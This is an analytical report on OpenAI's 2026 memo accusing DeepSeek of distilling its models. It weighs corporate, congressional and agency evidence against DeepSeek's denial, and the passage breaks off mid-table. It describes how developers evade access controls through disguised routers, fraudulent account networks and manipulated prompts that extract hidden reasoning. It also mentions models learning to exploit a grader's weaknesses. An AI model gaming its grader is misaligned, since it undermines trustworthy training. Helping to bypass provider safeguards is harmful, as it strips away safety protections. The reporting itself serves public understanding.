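# OpenAI's February 2026 memo to the House China committee accusing DeepSeek of distillation

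## DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's first accusation in January 2025

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, sent a memo to the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI told the committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still training its AI models on the outputs of American ones, and that DeepSeek employees were disguising their access to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg News report in the Taipei Times. Training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

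OpenAI first publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, in the days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The argument since then has mixed up four questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether DeepSeek collected the outputs of OpenAI's models, how much those outputs helped it, whether collecting them was unlawful, and what governments or companies should do. Nearly everything that OpenAI and US officials put forward in early 2025 concerned the first question.

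### DeepSeek and the $6 million figure

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, owned the company and paid for its research. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. Very few models could do this at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, which came out in preview in September 2024 and in full that December (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, Fortune). OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek made R1 open-weight, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model, and also offered it in a free app.

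DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled or beat the leading American models on a range of benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. On Monday 27 January investors sold AI-related technology shares, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Since 2022 the US government had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, expecting a shortage of computing power to slow Chinese developers. American companies were also investing heavily in enormous data centres. That same month OpenAI had helped launch Stargate, a $500 billion building programme, according to Data Center Dynamics. A Chinese model that came close to o1 for a few million dollars would have undercut both the chip controls and the building programme.

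The figure of a few million dollars covers only V3's training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The report multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, accounts for $5.328 million of that. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle accounts for $238,000, and post-training, the refinement that follows, for $10,000. DeepSeek had its own chips, so it did not actually pay this rent.

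The figure is for V3 and excludes the further training needed to make R1 from V3's base model. Reporters often applied it to R1 anyway. CyberScoop, for example, described $6 million as the cost of R1's final training run. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued the same week that V3 had not been as cheap as people thought.

The $5.576 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost of one training run, but not of everything DeepSeek spent to develop R1. Distillation entered the debate at this point because it offered another explanation for the low cost. If V3 or R1 learned some of its abilities from the answers of OpenAI's models, OpenAI had in effect paid for part of the model's development.

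### How distillation works

A developer first writes or collects a large set of prompts that target skills the student lacks. Software sends them to the teacher through its API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. The developer stores the answers and removes any that are wrong, garbled or repetitive. The developer then trains the student to imitate the remaining answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the training program calculates the probability the student assigned to each successive word of the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student's parameters to raise it. After many thousands of examples, the student tends to answer new prompts in the teacher's manner, often with some of its skill.

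Distillation does not require access to the teacher model's parameters, which stay on its owner's servers, and it does not produce a copy of the teacher. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of training but cannot steal an entire model. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

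The term "knowledge distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, although *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, connects it with 2006 work on "model compression". The Google researchers were working on image and speech recognition, and their student model learned from the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible label. Language model developers now mostly train the student on the teacher's written output instead.

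A teacher can do more than write answers for a student to copy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against Chinese distillation, distinguished four uses in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026):

| Use of the teacher | What the developer asks it for | Where the output enters the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | New problems, scenarios and answers | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
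| Reasoning traces | The working that precedes a final answer | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | Verdicts on which existing examples are duplicates, errors or junk | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Grading, as a reward model | Scores for the student's own answers | Reinforcement learning |

In reinforcement learning, listed in the last row, the student attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. A model that supplies the scores is called a reward model.

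To create synthetic data, a developer could ask the teacher model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The teacher returns a short solution: fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, but ten are divisible by both, so sixty are excluded and forty remain. The developer checks the answer, saves the problem and solution together, and fine-tunes the student model on this pair and thousands of others, so the student learns from the teacher's own sentences.

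When the teacher serves as a reward model, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Suppose the student makes four attempts. Two reach 40 by sound steps. The third subtracts the fifty and the twenty, forgets to add back the ten, and ends at 30. The fourth reaches 40 through two mistakes that cancel out. The developer sends all four to the teacher, which scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, the program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the attempts get weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the student more likely to write like the first two and less likely to write like the others. The student's training data includes the teacher's scores but none of its sentences, which makes this use of the teacher harder to detect in the finished model.

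A few lines of code could do most of that grading. A program that compares the final answer with 40 would reject the attempt that ended at 30, though it would also reward the one that reached 40 by luck. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek graded maths with rules of this kind and avoided AI graders for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek reported that an experimental model called R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, through rule-scored trial and error alone, with no example solutions to imitate. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations at the start, followed by further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rules can't grade helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for it on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. If OpenAI's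 models did contribute to R1, they more likely did so through the starting examples, the grading of open-ended answers or V3, the model R1 was built on, than through the rule-scored maths.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner pointed out, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models that it gave away, and used an R1-series model to improve the reasoning of the finished version of V3. Distilling other companies' models is also common. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that start-ups and academics very often train on the outputs of commercial models such as ChatGPT, because this gives them the benefit of expensive human feedback for free. The Azerbaijani news agency Report carried that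 story as *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025).

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to "use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and the December 2024 version also barred them from extracting data by automated means. CNAS and other accusers call distillation adversarial when a developer gains access that the teacher model's owner has forbidden. Toner classed a breach of such terms as a contractual violation. Whether OpenAI could enforce them against a company in Hangzhou is a further legal question.

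### From rumour to a congressional finding

According to Nolan, rumours of distillation by DeepSeek had circulated since it released V3, before R1, and some experts described V3 responses that suggested training on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Such responses are weak evidence on their own, because ChatGPT text is widespread online and a model can pick it up there.

David Sacks, whom President Trump had just put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, made the boldest statement. He said on Fox News on 28 January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he presented none. He said only that it was possible this amounted to theft of intellectual property.

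The next day Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, were investigating. According to these sources, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people withdraw a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024 and believed they "may be linked" to DeepSeek, and Microsoft had alerted OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment. Another unnamed person told the Financial Times that the two companies had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and had blocked them in 2024 on suspicion of distillation.

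This was the most specific evidence made public that month. The timing fits the accusation, since the data was withdrawn around the time of o1's preview and before the full release of R1. But nobody published the volume of data, the account names or the prompts, and heavy traffic alone doesn't show what the data was for. Prompts asking for thousands of worked solutions would look quite different from an ordinary business customer's, but only OpenAI and Microsoft could check.

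Although OpenAI held the logs, it was less certain in public than Sacks, who had cited its evidence. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, but declined to give details. It told Fortune that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and revoke the accounts behind them, but it again declined to give evidence about DeepSeek in particular. In a fuller statement later on 29 January, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share information as it learned more. Nolan added that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI might struggle to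 prove exactly what DeepSeek had done.

OpenAI's next major statement on DeepSeek did not mention distillation. On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its planned AI policy. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", citing no source for either description, and warned that the American lead in AI was narrow and shrinking. He judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models. It is unclear why he left out distillation. He was writing a public document about what the government should do, but he did raise the theft of American intellectual property in general terms, and the distillation charge would have supported his case. OpenAI may have been holding its material for a different audience.

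The House Select Committee is a bipartisan body set up to examine competition with China. On 16 April 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released an investigative report on DeepSeek. They found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, based on meetings with American industry leaders, who had expressed high confidence that it had, and on a written submission from OpenAI, which they quoted in part.

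The extract went much further than OpenAI's statements to the press. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards in its models to extract reasoning outputs, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. These accusations cover three of the four uses that CNAS later described. OpenAI added that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrasing matched those of its own models, and that DeepSeek had probably also used open-weight models to make synthetic data. The committee said that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

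If the claim about grading is right, it is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's published account, which says the scores came from rules and DeepSeek's own models. Readers in April 2025 could not tell which was right. The committee kept OpenAI's document on file and published no logs, payment records or matching passages. Its case for distillation therefore rested on testimony from DeepSeek's competitors, who were the only people who could have seen the traffic and who also stood to gain from the finding.

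The committee made stronger claims in its summary and press release than in the report's section on distillation. That section had the word "potential" in its title and described broken terms of service, while the summary called the distillation unlawful without naming a statute that DeepSeek had violated. In the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), Moolenaar presented what had been a likelihood as a fact, saying "We now know" that DeepSeek had exploited American models. The committee also cited an estimate that DeepSeek had about 60,000 Nvidia chips, compared with the 2,048 it had used to train V3. If that estimate is roughly right, hardware accounted for much of the gap between the $6 million figure and DeepSeek's real spending, regardless of what it took from OpenAI.

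## What the February 2026 memo says and the case for believing it

Ten months after that report, OpenAI wrote to the committee again. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, later cited it in testimony as a letter "on Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI expected DeepSeek to release a more powerful model around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. It wanted the committee to have "an updated assessment of [DeepSeek's] evolving distillation tactics" before the release, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI alleges DeepSeek copied its AI models, raises concerns with US lawmakers*.

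OpenAI's 2025 submission was about how DeepSeek made R1. In the February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek had continued distillation for another year despite OpenAI's defences. It complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its controls, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, went further in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), writing that DeepSeek had continued to steal from ChatGPT. In the passages that reporters quoted, OpenAI made the narrower charges of free-riding and evasion.

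### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its restrictions and reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. A third-party router passes a customer's requests on to an AI model, so the provider may see only the router's account, payment details and network address instead of the customer's. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so anyone in Hangzhou who wants to use them for any purpose has to get around its restrictions. A disguised route is therefore good evidence that someone broke OpenAI's access rules, but weak evidence that they were training a model.

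OpenAI could see the accounts and their behaviour in its own logs, but it inferred that they belonged to DeepSeek employees. The phrase "associated with" leaves unclear how strong that inference is. A DeepSeek email address on an account would be nearly conclusive, while a shared network address or a familiar pattern of prompts would be much weaker evidence.

OpenAI is more confident in the memo's next sentence, writing "We also know that DeepSeek employees developed code to access US AI models" and to obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways". Companies offer APIs for automated access, so the accusation depends on the purpose, distillation. OpenAI could have inferred that purpose from the prompts, if the employees requested thousands of worked solutions or scores on another model's answers. It could also have seen the code, for instance if the employees had asked ChatGPT to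 help write it. In the quoted passages, OpenAI doesn't give its basis for saying it knows this. It also refers to "US AI models" in general, so the code may have collected outputs from its competitors as well.

OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, who buy access to its models and sell it to users its controls would otherwise block. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had received the memo, described a large grey market in a 2026 report on how Chinese firms obtain American chips and models. One wholesale supplier provided access to more than 70 smaller operators and handled over $1 million of API usage a day. Another seller advertised its service for training models by distillation. The committee listed several large Chinese companies and two universities among that seller's customers, but not DeepSeek. It also found consumer listings with tens of thousands of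 sales, and most of those buyers presumably only wanted a chatbot. The committee's findings support OpenAI's account of how users get around its controls, but they don't show how much of the traffic is distillation.

OpenAI said that distillation methods had moved from copying reasoning traces to multi-stage pipelines. A developer might combine several of the uses that CNAS described, from writing problems to scoring the student model's attempts. If OpenAI is right, detection has become harder. A request for a full chain of thought stands out, but many companies have ordinary reasons to ask a model to find duplicates in a batch of text. As requests look more ordinary, OpenAI has to rely more on knowing who sent them.

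OpenAI reported that "the majority of adversarial distillation activity" on its platform "appears to originate from China, and occasionally from Russia". The word "appears" matters because a router that hides a customer's name can also hide the country. The majority is also only of the activity OpenAI caught, which excludes any operation that disguised itself well enough.

The passages that Bloomberg, Reuters and the committee quoted don't include the number of accounts or requests, the dates of the activity, or the name of any DeepSeek model trained on the outputs. Bloomberg's reporters took the model to be R1's successor. Without volumes, a reader can't tell whether a handful of engineers were trying out a competitor's product or an operation was supplying a whole training run. OpenAI had a reason to withhold some details, since explaining how it recognises accounts would help people evade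 detection. But a simple count would have revealed little, and Anthropic published one eleven days later. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the memo.

### OpenAI's defences and the safety argument

OpenAI told the committee that it tries to prevent distillation by using classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious requests or answers, and by having staff review suspect activity and ban accounts. It said it also hides its models' raw reasoning traces, as it has since o1. This removes some of the most useful training text, because a student model trained only on the final answer to a maths problem has much less to imitate than one trained on every step.

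OpenAI admitted that these measures had not stopped the practice. Toner told senators that distillation is hard to stop partly because it happens through a product companies want people to use, and many ways of restricting it would also flag legitimate customers. A firm that sends a million automated requests a week may be distilling a model or sorting insurance claims. According to Anthropic, some commercial proxy services also spread traffic across large networks of accounts, so banning one account does little to cut off access.

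The admission makes the memo somewhat more credible, because a company gains little with its customers by telling Congress that its controls don't stop everything. But the admission was also useful to OpenAI, since the memo asked the government for help.

OpenAI's safety argument was that copied capabilities come without the original safeguards. According to Bloomberg's account, which Deccan Chronicle carried at greater length in *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI named biology and chemistry as areas where this could lead to misuse. A company like OpenAI protects a model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly with systems around the model, such as classifiers that block answers and staff who ban accounts. Those systems stay with OpenAI. The refusals could in principle pass to the student model if its developer left examples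 of them in the training data, but a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to filter them out. If the developer then releases the student as an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can train away any remaining refusals.

Anthropic made much the same argument later that month. The argument is sound, but it applies to any capable model whose developer neglects safety. A DeepSeek model trained without any output from American models would also lack OpenAI's safeguards. Distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it gives a model dangerous abilities sooner, or to a higher standard, than its developer would have managed alone. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how much DeepSeek gained, and collecting outputs does not prove that it gained much.

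Much of the memo was about other things. OpenAI objected that DeepSeek's chatbot censors subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. It also discussed China's growth in power generation, which data centres depend on, and exports of AI chips, a current issue because the US Commerce Department had begun in January to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. The Lunar New Year release that had prompted the memo was late. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek released V4, another open-weight model, on 24 April, more than two months after the holiday, and claimed that it rivalled the leading American models on major benchmarks.

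### Google's and Anthropic's disclosures

Two other American companies published accounts of distillation in February 2026. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to distil its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting their reasoning. OpenAI had described the same target in 2025, so Google's account supports the general claim that people try to extract the hidden reasoning of American models in bulk. It gives little support to the charge against DeepSeek. Toner told senators that Chinese firms had carried out the attacks all three companies disclosed, but in summarising Google's findings, the committee said the attempts were "not limited to China" and did not link the 100,000 prompts to any company.

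Anthropic was much more specific. On 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It gave a figure for each company and outlined how it had made each attribution:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought | Basis for the attribution |
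|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

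"Agentic" here describes a model that carries out a task, such as fixing a program, over many steps instead of answering a single question. Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, apart from its text.

Anthropic's account is the best corroboration of the memo from the month OpenAI sent it. Anthropic keeps its own logs, and its investigators reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek. OpenAI had told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade responses, and Just Security, a law and national security journal, pointed out that DeepSeek had also used Claude this way, as a reward model. This needn't contradict DeepSeek's published account of how it graded R1's training, because DeepSeek has trained other models since.

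However, DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, while MiniMax accounts for about 80%. Using the full 16 million as a measure of what DeepSeek did therefore overstates it by a factor of about a hundred. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could still be useful, since it trained R1's helpfulness grader on only 66,000 pairs of answers.

Anthropic also could not see what happened on OpenAI's platform. If DeepSeek's researchers used false accounts to distil Claude, it is more likely that they did the same to OpenAI's models, which were at least as well known. That inference is reasonable, but it does not confirm the routers, the code or any particular account in the memo. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had without publishing the evidence, so outsiders have to trust its reading of its logs, just as they have to trust OpenAI's. The MiniMax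 case is a little easier to check because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and outsiders could compare the timing with MiniMax's public plans.

Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese AI companies. She knows the field well and was sceptical that distillation explained most of China's progress, so her agreement carries some weight. But she cited disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as her evidence for these attacks, so her testimony is an expert reading of the companies' claims and not a further source for them.

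### The accusation against Moonshot and the US agencies' advisory

OpenAI made a more detailed accusation on 30 September 2026, this time against Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says OpenAI broke up an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning, which users are not shown. OpenAI said it first saw the activity in the first week of July, and that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

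If that is correct, at least one of the defences OpenAI had described in February had a serious gap. Hiding a model's reasoning is only a partial barrier if a customer can get the model to reveal it. The episode also supports OpenAI's claim that the methods were becoming more sophisticated.

Moonshot's link to the campaign is less well established than the campaign itself. OpenAI connected Moonshot with only a core cluster of the activity, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, so two companies have now described similar conduct by the same developer. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, placed OpenAI's accusation in the context of the growing rivalry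 between Washington and Beijing over AI. OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot is only background to the charge against DeepSeek, because it comes from the same accuser and concerns a different company and activity that began five months after the memo.

The same month, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, directly supported the charge against DeepSeek in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They stated that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data from American models. Like OpenAI, they described requests sent through intermediaries that hide a user's details. They also listed the models DeepSeek had used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

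This could be the most valuable corroboration, because the National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence and does not have to depend on what American companies tell it. But the agencies gave no source for the list, and they may have compiled it from the companies' reports. The list also includes two models that came out too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, whereas GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but August and September also fall outside the period they gave.

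GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before V3 and R1, so those entries fit the accusation OpenAI first made in January 2025. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled, is not on the list. The GPT-5 entry is the most relevant to the February memo because, if accurate, it means DeepSeek was still collecting outputs from OpenAI's models more than six months after it released R1.

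## The case for doubting the memo

### DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek had answered part of the accusation five months before OpenAI sent the memo. In September 2025, Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper by DeepSeek researchers Guo, Yang and colleagues. In its supplement, they wrote that they had trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. They also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

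DeepSeek said any resemblance between V3 and OpenAI's models could be accidental, because some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models, and V3 might have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek also said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training.

DeepSeek could plausibly have picked up OpenAI model output from web pages, and this could explain why V3 sometimes sounded like GPT-4. It is a poor explanation for any match with o1's hidden reasoning, which users could hardly have posted online in bulk. It also can't explain the accounts and routers described in the memo, since nobody needs an OpenAI account to read web pages.

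DeepSeek also tested whether a model could learn to reason without having seen o1's output. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Chinese model released in August 2024, a month before o1's preview, and trained it for about 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. So a model can improve this much without o1's output. But 22.3% is far below the 77.9% that R1-Zero reached, and Qwen's training data could still have included worked solutions from GPT-4. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's output in practice.

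Outside experts found the denial fairly persuasive. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who peer-reviewed the paper, said he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 led him to think that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked well enough without them.

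The denial's main weakness is that it is narrower than the accusation. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of using its models to grade answers and filter training data, and a developer can do both without copying any reasoning examples. The statement about web pages and e-books covers only V3's pre-training, not the fine-tuning data collected later, part of which DeepSeek reused for R1. The statement also could not have covered an accusation about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor in early 2026.

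DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data with the paper. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires data. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. That is fair for the algorithms, which other laboratories can run, but referees had no comparable way to check where the data came from.

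### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Without OpenAI's logs, an outside reader can't tell a mistaken attribution from a correct one.

The memo's attribution could mislead in two ways. First, the accounts might belong to someone else, because resellers mix their customers' traffic together. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Second, the accounts might belong to DeepSeek staff whose work had little to do with the company's main models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's disclosure, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that a small team was responsible for the Claude accounts and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation did not know about it. If the same was true on OpenAI's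 platform, the memo could be right about the employees and still mislead readers about how DeepSeek trains its models.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that secrecy is normal in security work and that the accusers have shared information with each other. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, but it did not say which companies or cases. It also gave details of DeepSeek's activity that are hard to explain as ordinary use. It said the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Their prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which few customers would want in bulk unless they were making training data.

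The quoted passages from OpenAI's memo contain nothing as specific. An independent auditor could help by reading the logs under a confidentiality agreement. Toner described this arrangement to senators as a way to verify other sensitive information held by AI companies. She also urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails and memos in which Chinese companies had planned distillation campaigns. Such documents would be much better evidence of intent than traffic logs.

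Researchers without access to the logs can compare the models' outputs, but the results are difficult to interpret. For example, Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude. Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that this happens because their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning text extracted from Claude. DeepSeek's explanation for V3 was that it had learned from ChatGPT text on the web, which would lead to similar behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need control models whose developers had used the same web data but had not queried OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek's outputs were much closer to OpenAI's than the control models' outputs were, the web would be a less likely explanation. Even then, the comparison could not detect whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models only to grade answers.

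Benchmark scores are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. CNAS observed that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, because technical skills may be easier to extract. Chinese labs could also have produced it by spending limited computing power on economically useful skills. CNAS, which favours action against Chinese distillation, conceded that analysts cannot tell these explanations apart without data they don't have.

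### How much distillation could have contributed

Even if OpenAI is right about every account, DeepSeek could have gained little from distillation. Toner, who accepted that Chinese companies were distilling American models, told senators that distillation was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in their ability to follow American companies so quickly. She said several other factors were at least as important, including the real inventiveness of Chinese researchers and the acquisition of secrets by hacking and recruiting insiders. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from leading models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

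Lambert gave a technical reason for doubt. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a model's final performance than it used to, and it requires the model to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers still helps at the start, especially when a developer moves into a new subject, but a long process of further training follows. Even strong teachers don't always help, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher's output made the student worse. If Lambert is right that distillation used to matter more, the outputs DeepSeek allegedly collected in 2024 were probably more useful to it than a similar quantity collected in 2026.

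The size of the Claude campaigns gives a rough check on these arguments. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Those two companies accounted for about 99% of the total. CNAS applied the estimate to all three companies and compared it with R1's supervised fine-tuning data, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that even divided among the three companies, the volume would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude".

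DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, so an equal division is misleading. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens.

| Quantity | Tokens | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's estimate for the campaigns | 150–400 billion | 23 to 63 times as much |
| One-third of that, as CNAS divided it | 50–133 billion | 8 to 21 times as much |
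| DeepSeek's reported exchanges | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times as much |

CNAS's figure for DeepSeek, an equal third of the exchanges, is therefore more than thirty times too high, and even that third is only about one order of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's own exchanges with Claude come to less than the R1 data. The gap is narrower with DeepSeek's published figures, which list 804,745 fine-tuning examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek's exchanges amount to between 35% and 87% of that total.

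Lambert called the likely effect on DeepSeek's next model "negligible". That may be too strong if most of the exchanges were usable worked solutions. But some were grading requests, which could be much shorter than 10,000 tokens, and developers usually discard part of what they collect. The exchanges were also all with Claude, so they do not measure how much DeepSeek used OpenAI's models.

CNAS answered the sceptics differently, arguing that the accused firms are technically skilled and face fierce competition, so their investment in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not working. The argument is reasonable for MiniMax, which made 13 million exchanges and switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It is much weaker for DeepSeek. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 3.75 billion tokens would cost less than $100,000,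 which a company could spend on an experiment without expecting much from it.

CNAS also cited the weakness of China's industry for supplying expert training data, and a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies needed to stop relying on shortcuts. Both suggest that distillation matters to Chinese developers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, went further and called distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. That judgement is about Chinese models in general and does not show how much DeepSeek gained.

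DeepSeek's own experiments are better evidence that distillation can be powerful. Its researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using only large-scale reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When they instead fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, it scored 72.6%. They concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The student was also far smaller than its teacher, so a model the size of V3 might gain less.

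Their results for R1 itself point the other way. The first set of example conversations, one of the places where an outside teacher could most easily have contributed, actually lowered the model's maths score:

| Version | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
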